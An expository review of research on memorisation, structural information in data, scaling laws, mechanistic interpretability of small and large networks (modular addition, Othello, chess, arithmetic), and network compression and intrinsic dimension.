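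Suppose a training set has a million examples, and 200,000 of them are the only example of their kind. If these kinds have an average frequency of one in two million, together they make up 10% of new cases. A learner that forgets them and guesses between two labels gets half of these cases wrong, which lowers its accuracy by five percentage points. If the average frequency is instead one in a billion, forgetting all 200,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

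The theorem therefore depends on the data having a long tail, meaning that rare cases together make up a large share of the data, and on the label of one kind of case revealing little about the labels of others. If a general rule gives the right answer for a rare case, the learner doesn't need to store that case. The theorem assumes that such rules are uncommon, and the dispute about natural data is partly about how often they exist.

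Feldman counts an example as memorised if a model is much more likely to get it right when trained on it than when trained without it. Such memorisation may take only a bit or two per example, enough to record the label. Brown and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, constructed tasks that require far more. They proved that any model close to the best possible accuracy on these tasks must contain nearly all the information in a large share of its training examples, even if most of that information turns out to be irrelevant. The result holds for any training method and any type of model.

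One of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting the next symbol in a text. The learner sees some strings only once and doesn't know which part of a string a later question will be about, so it has to keep almost all of each string, even though answering any one question takes only a single symbol.

Both results show that high accuracy can require a long model. Whether it does for photographs or text depends on how closely they resemble the invented tasks. The need to store single cases also decreases if the number of kinds is limited. In the earlier example of 10,000 people with random numbers, each person soon appears many times, and the table never exceeds 200,000 bits.

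### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues measured structural information, the length of the best model that an observer with limited computation can use, in web pages, records of chess games people had played online, and small greyscale images. Each of the three datasets contained five billion tokens (one caption in the paper gives one billion, but the text and experimental details give five). A token was a single character of text or chess notation, or a single pixel.

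They trained networks with up to 160 million weights, using at most 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, and measured each model's length with a method called requential coding. A teacher network trains on the real data, and a student network trains on data that the teacher generates. The code records only the information the student needs to reproduce the teacher's data, which is little when the two networks make similar predictions. Anyone with this record can repeat the student's training and obtain the same network, so the length of the record is a description length for that network.

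The web text contained the most structural information, followed by chess and then images, but structure was a tiny part of the total in all three. The images contained the most information overall, but over 99% of it was random, mainly the exact shades of pixels. This partly supports both views. A model doesn't have to learn most of the detail in natural data, as those who see simple structure would expect. But text, which language models learn from, has more structure to learn than chess, even though the rules of chess are short.

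The comparison is limited because a character and a pixel are very different units, and because the images come from CIFAR-5M, a collection that an image-generating network produced. Real photographs may have a different amount of structure. The form of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained one set of models on chess games with the moves first and the final board last, and another set on the same games with the board first. With enough computation, putting the board first gave more structural information. To predict the moves, a network had to work out how the game could have reached that position, whereas computing the board from the moves is easy.

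After further training on the new task of judging which player was ahead, the models that had seen the board first did significantly better. So the measurements seem to track something that networks learn and reuse. But they measure how much a network absorbs from data in a particular form, which isn't a fixed property of chess or of English.

### From five billion tokens to a trillion

Five billion tokens is small by the standards of current language models. To estimate the structure in larger sets, Finzi and colleagues used scaling laws, which are formulas that other researchers had fitted to the losses of many networks. For a network with N weights and D training tokens, they take the loss to be

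L(N, D) = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited network, and the other constants depend on the type of data. The area between the loss curve and the final loss gives an estimate of how much the network has learned. With unlimited computation, the best two-part code trains the network on as many tokens as there are in the data it has to encode, and the structural information approaches

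S = [β/(1 − β)] × D₀^β × D^(1−β).

The structure in a fixed set of data therefore runs out, in the sense that beyond some point more computation reveals almost nothing new. But the total structure grows if the data keep growing. With β = 0.3, doubling the data multiplies the structural information by 2^0.7, or about 1.6, and a thousand times as much data multiplies it by about 126. After that thousandfold increase, the structural information per token is about an eighth of its earlier value.

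The constants that Finzi and colleagues list give these results for a trillion tokens:

| Data | β | Effect of doubling the data | Structural information in a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | × 1.64 | 11 GB |
| Images of 32 × 32 codes | 0.560 | × 1.36 | 1.7 GB |
| Video, as codes | 0.718 | × 1.22 | 0.9 GB |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.399 | × 1.52 | 0.6 GB |

(For the rows with codes, another network first replaced the pixels with entries from a fixed list, which removes fine detail.) By the same formula, a trillion tokens of text compress to about 340 gigabytes in total, of which the model takes up 11 gigabytes, or about 3%. By this estimate, the best model of a large collection of text is much shorter than the text, but still far too long for a person to read or follow as an explanation.

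Finzi and colleagues trained their own networks only on the smaller sets, so most of this depends on the fitted formula continuing to hold beyond them. The fits for images are erratic. For raw pixels, β is 0.57 at a resolution of 8 × 8, 0.82 at 16 × 16 and 0.40 at 32 × 32. Estimates from the area under a loss curve are also typically several times larger than those from requential coding, so the 11-gigabyte estimate may be several times too high.

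The future shape of the loss curve matters even more. If the source had a fixed number of parameters, the gap between the loss and its floor would eventually shrink as 1/D, where D is the amount of data, and the structural information would then grow only with the logarithm of D. Someone who expects text to run out of structure can predict that its loss curve will eventually follow this pattern. Finzi and colleagues prove, without assuming a power law, that with unlimited computation the best model never gets shorter as the data grow, but their proof allows for a model that stops growing.

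The estimates also depend on how efficiently networks learn. In the formula, a lower β means that the loss falls more slowly and the data contain more structure. A new training method that learned from fewer examples could lower the estimate for the same text.

### Whether a power law shows that data are complex

Some researchers have tried to find out which features of data determine the shape of loss curves. Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, generated artificial languages from grammars of varying complexity and trained language models of different sizes on each. The scaling laws changed with the grammar. As the languages became harder for the compression program gzip to shrink, the best use of computation shifted toward more data rather than a larger model.

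This is good evidence that data affect scaling, but gzip can't distinguish structure from randomness. It can't compress a series of coin flips, for example, even though a network has nothing to learn from them. The grammars were also short enough to write down, so a short program could model each of these languages given enough time. The loss still followed scaling laws over the range Pandey tested.

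*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurements of a text to predict how fast a model's loss falls with more data. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart. The second is how much the uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the losses of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch for the paper.

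A rough calculation shows how two such measurements could be enough. Suppose correlations between tokens n apart weaken as n^(−b). Random variation in a sample of D tokens hides any correlation much weaker than D^(−1/2), so a model can learn to use context up to a distance of about D^(1/(2b)). If n tokens of context bring the uncertainty about the next token to within n^(−c) of its minimum, the excess loss falls as D^(−c/(2b)).

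This calculation doesn't take into account what the text is about or how long a program for it would be. Cagnetta and colleagues found a power law both in WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia, and in TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories written by language models. Those models have a fixed number of weights, so an observer with enough computation could model any number of their stories with a program of fixed length, even if the curve has looked smooth so far.

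Dębowski derives scaling from an even simpler property of text. Under Zipf's law, the k-th most common word has a frequency of roughly k^−α, with α close to 1. He proves a series of theorems that lead from this law to the growth of vocabulary, then to Hilberg's law, and finally to a limit on how fast a model's loss can fall. Each step needs its own assumptions, and the step from vocabulary to Hilberg's law assumes a source like the Santa Fe process, with its independent facts. (Michaud and colleagues had earlier obtained scaling laws from the same process by treating its facts as skills.)

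The predicted and measured exponents agree only loosely. If S₁ grows with an exponent of 0.8, the Santa Fe process predicts that loss falls as D^−0.2 with more data and as N^−0.25 with more weights. Kaplan and colleagues measured exponents of 0.095 for data and 0.076 for weights in 2020, while the later fit in Finzi and colleagues' table gives 0.285 and 0.339. The later values exceed the limits that Dębowski's theorem sets for an exponent of 0.8, so either 0.8 is too high or real text violates one of the theorem's assumptions. Dębowski doubts that theory can fully explain such varied measurements.

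Power laws therefore arise from very different sources, including a list of random facts, a short grammar and a smooth function of many variables, for which Sharma and Kaplan showed a power law in the number of weights. They are weak evidence of what kind of structure the data have but better evidence of how much, because a loss that is still falling means the network is still learning from the data, even if what it learns has a shorter description.

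No finite measurement can show that this will continue forever. Suppose the Santa Fe process had only a trillion facts. After a billion statements, a network would encounter new facts at about 95% of the rate it would with an endless list, so the two lists would be hard to tell apart. After a trillion statements, the rate would be about 20% lower than with an endless list, even though the network would have seen fewer than 1% of the facts.

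## Networks trained on formal tasks and networks trained on natural text

Besides using loss curves and compression programs, researchers have studied the internal workings of trained networks to see how much a short account can explain. The most complete accounts so far are of networks trained on formal tasks, in which a short exact rule determines the correct output. This would be expected if simple data lead to simple networks, but these networks are also far smaller than language models and see each example far more often. Researchers also choose formal tasks partly because they expect to understand the result.

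### Adding numbers on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

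The network places each number on several circles. On circle k, the number a lies at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113, so k is the number of times that the sequence from 0 to 112 winds round the circle. The network then adds the angles of the two numbers a and b. If x = w_k a and y = w_k b are these angles, it uses the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

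Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

where α_k is the strength of circle k. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

Take 3 + 6 modulo 7 with a single circle and k = 1. Each number is 51.4° further round than the one before, so 3 lies at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°, the position of 2. The scores are:

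| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers, one circle barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the two answers next to it on the circle, which score 0.998. The network uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and each puts different numbers next to each other. If all five have equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is one too high scores −1.97.

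The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Better evidence comes from changing the network. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. When they removed everything from the scores except the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. If the formula were wrong, this would probably have removed something the network needed. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of those frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing.

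Before it used this method, the network memorised its 3,800 or so training pairs, a list that would take about 26,000 bits to write down. It did badly on new pairs until roughly 10,000 passes through the data, although the circles had begun to form long before that. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, then removed the memorised part. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never learned to handle new pairs. Producing a simple network therefore took long training and pressure towards small weights, as well as a simple rule in the data.

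### A second method for the same sum

The task doesn't determine the method either. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found that some of them take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding the angles. On a clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4 modulo 12. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 2, and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line a midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm, because the lines divide the disc into slices, and they call adding the angles the clock algorithm.

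The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre itself. Its scores show this weakness:

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The first factor is zero for opposite numbers, so every answer gets the same score. Networks compensate by using several circles. One network got 33% of sums right with one circle, 91% with three and 100% with six.

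Small changes in design determine which method a network learns. The clock algorithm requires multiplying coordinates, which attention can do. When Zhong and colleagues weakened the attention, networks learned the pizza algorithm instead. Many networks used neither algorithm. Among those that answered every test sum correctly, only 34% of one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later study.

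*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity and cites Zhong and colleagues as part of its evidence. Zhong and colleagues used a strict test for circles, so some of the networks that failed it may have had imperfect ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, a short description could cover many networks, but explaining a particular network would still require adding the details that distinguish it from the others.

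Even the well-studied networks had a gap in the middle. Researchers had shown what went into the neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons did the work. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) worked out by hand a set of weights that solves the task, though *Modular addition without black-boxes* objects that it didn't show that trained networks follow the formula. The later paper explains the neurons of a pizza network. The midpoint gives half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double it. Each neuron computes a cosine with its own shift and sets negative values to zero. The shifts are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates the area under a curve by thin rectangles:

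∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)).

Here φ is the shift, which runs once around the circle, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and k includes the factor 2π/59. The error of this approximation is 3–5% in the network the paper studies most closely.

The same paper found that the clock formula fitted this network's final scores better than the pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variation versus 86%. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which helps with opposite numbers. This second wave makes the explanation longer, even though researchers thought they largely understood the network. Only 100 of 151 networks trained from different random starts matched the explanation closely enough for the paper to calculate error bounds.

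### How much an explanation shortens a proof

A proof can test whether an explanation of a network compresses anything. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The simplest proof runs a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, and a good explanation should make most of those runs unnecessary.

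These networks attend about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, and they copy whatever gets the most attention. Because of how attention works, a proof can cover every input by checking only those with at most three different numbers. An even shorter proof uses the whole explanation, grouping together all numbers well below the largest one and assuming the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

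| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Free parameters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Check up to three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |

Using the whole explanation makes the proof 67 million times shorter but lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by about 30 percentage points. The networks' actual accuracy doesn't change. The guarantee is weaker because the weights contain many small irregularities, and a proof that doesn't show why these mostly cancel out in practice has to allow for all of them adding up. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation of the cancelling exists. If they are right, even a network for a very simple task contains something incompressible that comes from the network rather than the data.

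The last column shows how many numbers are still needed to describe a network's behaviour, given the explanation. For the shortest proof in the table, that count is about 8,000, and each network has only about 8,300 weights. So the explanation greatly reduces the checking, but it doesn't give a much shorter description than the weights do.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* had a similar problem. Without trying every input, it could prove only an upper bound of 48–70% on the error of the rectangle approximation, when the true error was 3–5%. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained useful proofs for most of its networks on a broader family of tasks that includes combining rotations or reorderings. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers wrote the earlier proofs by hand, and that this is the main obstacle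 to applying the method to larger networks.

### Othello and its thousand patterns

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights, was trained on lists of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. The lists didn't include the rules or a board, but more than 99% of its predictions are legal.

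Part of the network's method is easy to describe. A simple formula applied to its internal state shows whether each square is empty or belongs to the player about to move or the opponent. If researchers change this internal board, the predicted moves change to match. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

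*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the online forum LessWrong, examined how the network works out the state of the board and which moves are legal. It found many small rules. For example, if a player has just taken square A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule makes the network more likely to classify B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct it. To find legal moves, the network uses neurons that detect particular arrangements of discs. Of the 1,036 arrangements that make a move legal, neurons in three of the layers detect about three-quarters almost perfectly. The report tentatively concludes that the network has no single algorithm, though it could not rule one out.

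In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe each neuron by a small decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about a position. In layer 5, such trees fitted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. Replacing the well-fitted neurons with their trees preserved most of the network's accuracy.

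They also switched off the neurons that seemed to detect one arrangement. For 48 of the squares, the probability of the move that this arrangement allowed fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different arrangement made the same move legal. The neurons affect the moves their trees describe, but other parts of the network usually still predict the move without them, so the account is incomplete even for the most orderly part of the network.

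A large collection of rules can still have a short description. In Othello, there are 21 ways to trap discs in each direction along a row of eight squares. Counting the same way along every row, column and diagonal gives 1,036 arrangements, so one sentence is enough to generate the whole list. A reader of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* commented that, in general, a short program with loops looks like many unrelated checks when a machine runs them all at once. But the network's neurons don't divide the list evenly. Different neurons detect different groups of arrangements, so a full description would still have to include which arrangements each neuron detects.

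The network also has only eight layers, while updating the board move by move can take 60 steps in a row. Finzi and colleagues found the same limit with rule 54, where models that couldn't run the rule repeatedly had to learn a long catalogue instead.

The source of the games matters too. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compared an Othello network trained on random games with one trained on championship games, testing whether each could keep playing legally after being forced off its preferred moves. The network trained on random games did so almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Both sets of games followed the same rules, but championship games contain strategy and rarely reach unusual positions. There were also far fewer championship games, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

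### Chess without a short summary

Chess also has short rules, and a network can play it very well without searching ahead. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer with 270 million weights that learned to imitate Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Its training data came from 10 million games and included 15 billion Stockfish evaluations of individual moves. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

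Nobody has a short account of how such networks choose a move, though researchers have identified parts of the process. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) studied the network behind another program, Leela Chess Zero. In some positions, the network represents good future moves, and its choice of move depends on those representations. This suggests that it has learned something like looking ahead, which would be a more general method than a list of patterns, but the evidence covers only certain positions.

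Other skills look more specialised. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example of its network recognising a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break, and finding the only move that draws. Such examples show what a network can do but don't list everything it knows. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a Leela network with 15 layers and 32 attention heads in each. Without searching, the network won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100.

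Endgame tables show how long a record of perfect play can be. To build one, a program lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks the checkmates. It then works backwards, marking a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws.

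Such tables now cover all endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. There are more than 400 trillion seven-piece positions, and Syzygy, a widely used compressed set of tables, stores their results in about 18 terabytes. That is about a third of a bit per position, so the results contain a lot of regularity. A short program can generate the tables, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small. But nobody knows a short set of rules that would quickly find the best move in all these positions. Such rules do exist for some endings, such as a king and pawn against a lone king, which textbooks cover in a few pages. Other endings require hundreds of accurate moves, many of which even strong players can't explain.

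Short rules alone therefore don't explain why modular addition gave such a neat result. It also has a symmetry that a network can use in very few steps. Adding one to either number rotates each circle by a fixed angle, whichever numbers the network starts with, so the same method works for all 113 numbers. In chess, by contrast, moving a single pawn one square can turn a win into a draw.

### Circuits in networks trained on text

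*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) gave the first detailed account of a language model's behaviour on ordinary sentences, though only for a very narrow skill. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which requires finding the names, ruling out the one that occurs twice and producing the other. The paper traced this skill to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. With the other heads disabled, the model's preference for the right name was 87% as strong as before.

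Even for this task, the circuit was messier than the three steps suggest. Some heads made the right answer less likely, and when the researchers disabled the heads that normally copied the name, other heads copied it instead. The sentences came from a few templates, and the task follows a short rule. The 87% therefore applies to one kind of sentence and is weak evidence of how much of GPT-2 a collection of such circuits could explain.

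Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, cover more varied behaviour. Researchers first train a substitute for part of the network. The substitute has 30 million features, of which a few are active at once. For a given prompt, the researchers then trace which features affect which others as the network computes the next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active and lead to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento.

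Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only part of what happens. The researchers judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the figure isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 87%. A short explanation of one answer also isn't a short explanation of the network. Each graph needs only a few of the features, but different prompts need different ones, so a full account would have to include all the features that matter.

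The study of line breaks by Gurnee and colleagues probably gives the clearest account of any behaviour in the same model. Its figure of 95% for six dimensions measures how simple the model's representation of the count is, not how many line breaks the account explains. Counting characters is a formal task that the model learned from natural text. So even in a language model, the clearest explanation is of a behaviour with a short, exact rule.

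### Arithmetic inside language models

Arithmetic comes closest to a controlled comparison because it has a short rule, as modular addition does, but a language model learns it from ordinary text, along with everything else in that text.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that several language models rely on a small share of their neurons for arithmetic. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and makes some answers more likely. Their combined effect usually favours the right answer, though no single neuron gives it. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

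*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a tidier account of how three models with six to eight billion weights add. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argue that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm. On the circle that repeats every ten, each number is 36° further round than the one before. To find the last digit of 36 + 59, the model can add the angles for 6 and 9, which are 216° and 324°. The total, 540°, is the same direction as 180°, the position of 5.

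The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 could get its information from the ten-step circle, even though it looks like a separate heuristic. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mixture when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer and another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one.

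So a network trained on natural text can still learn the kind of structure that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network. But the explanation is less complete, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not work out exactly how the models combine two helices into a third, which is the step that performs the addition. Part of the extra complexity may come from ordinary decimal numbers, since the model has to get the size of the answer right as well as its last digits. Neurons that serve other tasks may also contribute.

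### Data, size, training and the choice of task

An eight-billion-weight language model is about 35,000 times the size of the network that Nanda and colleagues explained. Their network made 40,000 passes through its training data, whereas a language model is trained on most passages only once or a few times. After 1,400 passes, the small network had done little more than memorise its training examples. Language models may therefore look complicated because their training ends before they learn simpler methods, rather than because no simpler methods for predicting text exist.

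Researchers' choices make the comparison even less fair. They pick formal tasks whose solutions they can roughly guess, and they are more likely to publish explanations that work. In language models, too, they have mostly studied behaviours that follow a rule, such as choosing a name or adding two numbers. There is little reason to expect a similar circuit for recalling an arbitrary fact, such as the colour of the balloons in a song.

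An experiment could separate these causes by changing only the answers a network learns. One network would learn the addition table modulo 113, a second would learn the same table with 10% of the answers replaced at random, and a third would learn a completely random table. All three would have the same design, size, training time and weight decay. The first table can be described in one line. Describing the exceptions in the second takes about 14,700 bits, and describing the third takes about 87,000. Researchers who didn't know which network was which would try to explain each one, and others would measure how long the explanations were and how well they predicted the answers.

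If the data determine how long the explanations are, the explanations should get longer from the first network to the third. The second network would also show whether training keeps a rule separate from its exceptions, as Lillicrap and Kording's division between principles and data would require. Repeating the experiment with larger networks and fewer passes would show how much size and training time add to the length. For text, the researchers would need passages of increasing complexity and would have to choose at random which behaviours to explain.

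Eldan and Li (2023) trained small networks on *TinyStories*, a dataset of stories that use only words a young child would know. Networks with fewer than 10 million weights learned to write fluent stories in this style, although much larger networks trained on ordinary text often struggle to stay coherent. Eldan and Li also reported that individual neurons in a small network were easier to interpret than those in GPT-2 XL. But GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion weights and learned from web pages, so the two networks differed in both size and training data.

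A later collection, SimpleStories (Finke and colleagues, 2025), gives researchers more control because the instructions for each story specify properties such as theme and style. Researchers can then vary one property of the text while keeping the network the same. But in both collections, language models wrote the stories to be simple, and the stories leave out most of the rare names, facts and special cases that may make a model of natural text long.

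## How much of a trained network's size the data require

A language model with eight billion weights may not need that many to do what it does. Hasson and colleagues used 180,600 weights to fit a sine curve, and Wolfram's rule arrays reached a simple target by complicated routes, so training can produce a network much more complex than the data require. Researchers measure this excess by shrinking networks until their performance suffers, or by estimating how much information the weights hold.

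### Removing, rounding and copying weights

Pruning sets some of a trained network's weights to zero, usually those closest to zero, and then trains the rest briefly to recover lost accuracy. In *Deep Compression*, Han, Mao and Dally (2016) removed about nine-tenths of AlexNet's weights this way. They then rounded the remaining weights to a short list of shared values and stored the most common values in fewer bits. The file shrank from 240 megabytes to 6.9, and the network recognised images as well as before. AlexNet was an easy case, because over 90% of its weights were in three layers that later designs mostly omitted.

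Large language models have shrunk less. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, set at least half the weights of a 175-billion-weight model to zero with little loss of accuracy. The share of space saved is smaller than the share of weights removed, because the file must also record which weights remain. If half remain, in no regular pattern, that record takes about one bit per original weight. Pruning half the weights therefore reduces the average storage per original weight from 16 bits to 9, or from 4 bits to only 3 if the weights are stored at 4 bits each.

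Rounding the weights should do less harm in larger models, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). The loss rises steeply when the weights move in a few directions but hardly at all in most others, so most of the rounding error barely affects the loss. The paper's measurements of how quickly this sensitivity drops off support the argument, although they don't meet all of its mathematical conditions.

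Distillation trains a small network to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT (Sanh and colleagues, 2019), trained to imitate the language model BERT, has 40% fewer weights but kept 97% of BERT's score on tests of language understanding. A small network trained by imitation often does better than one of the same size trained only on the data. In these cases the small network can represent the better solution, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Some of a large network's weights may therefore be needed only to make training work.

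### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, restricted training so that only a few numbers could change, and looked for the smallest number that was enough. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw all D starting weights, θ₀, at random and freeze them.
2. Choose a much smaller number d, draw d random directions in the space of possible weights, and freeze those too. They form the columns of a matrix P.
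3. Train d numbers, z, which start at zero and set how far the weights move in each direction. The network's weights are always θ = θ₀ + Pz.
4. Repeat with larger values of d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of one trained in the ordinary way.

The value of d that achieves this is the intrinsic dimension of the task for that network. It counts directions in the weights, whereas Pope and colleagues counted directions in the images.

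A simple example shows why the method works. Suppose 1,000 weights are split into ten groups of 100, and the first group has to add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. The weights can move in 990 independent directions without breaking any of these ten conditions. Ten random directions are enough to meet all the conditions, but nine almost never are. The method therefore finds the number of conditions, however many weights there are.

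For real tasks, Li and colleagues measured these dimensions:

| Task | Weights | Dimension for 90% of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 562 | 4 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), convolutional network | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| The video game Pong, from pixels | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
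| Handwritten digits with shuffled labels | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

The fully connected network for digits can be rebuilt from two random seeds and 750 numbers, which take 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 kilobytes for the full set of weights. Li and colleagues also tried 20 fully connected networks of different shapes, the largest with 24 times as many weights as the smallest. The intrinsic dimension varied only by a factor of 1.33, so nearly all the extra weights were redundant.

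The number of dimensions needed depended far more on the data than on the size of the network. The same network needed about 750 dimensions to learn digits with the correct labels and 190,000 to memorise shuffled ones. This supports both sides of the dispute, since real digits have simple structure that can be learned with few dimensions, while arbitrary facts require many.

The ImageNet result fits Lillicrap and Kording's view better, because even 500,000 dimensions, 40% of the network's weights, were not enough. But the network, SqueezeNet, was designed to be small, so it had fewer unneeded weights. Random directions are also an inefficient way to describe a network. The 50,000 shuffled labels contain at most 166,000 bits, while the 190,000 numbers used to fit them take up 6.1 million bits at 32 bits each, about 37 times as many.

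*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the result depends on how much extra loss the experimenter tolerates and on the training method, since training may not reach a good solution that the subspace contains. In its experiments, networks that were pruned and then trained further often reached a low loss with fewer free numbers than random subspaces needed.

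The measured dimension also depends on the 90% threshold, which Li and colleagues chose partly because the dimension needed for full performance varied widely and sometimes came close to the total number of weights. If a task has many rare cases, the last few points of accuracy may require most of the network's weights, and the threshold leaves those points out.

When the data follow a known equation, training in a very small subspace can be enough for full performance. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) trained networks to solve a physics equation. Training along ten random directions reached the same final loss as training every weight, but took longer.

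### Adapting a trained model with a few numbers

The subspace method gives much smaller figures when θ₀ is a trained model instead of a random start. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) reports adapting RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million weights, to judge whether two sentences mean the same. With 207 trained numbers, the model reached 90% of the accuracy it had when all its weights were trained. That is a lenient target for a yes-or-no task, since guessing gets at least half the answers right.

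The count of numbers needed fell steadily as a smaller version of RoBERTa went through its original training, and it was generally lower for models with more weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret this count as the description length of the new task for someone who already has the trained model. A large model can shorten that description. But the 207 numbers don't include what the model learned in its original training, so they don't measure how large the model had to be.

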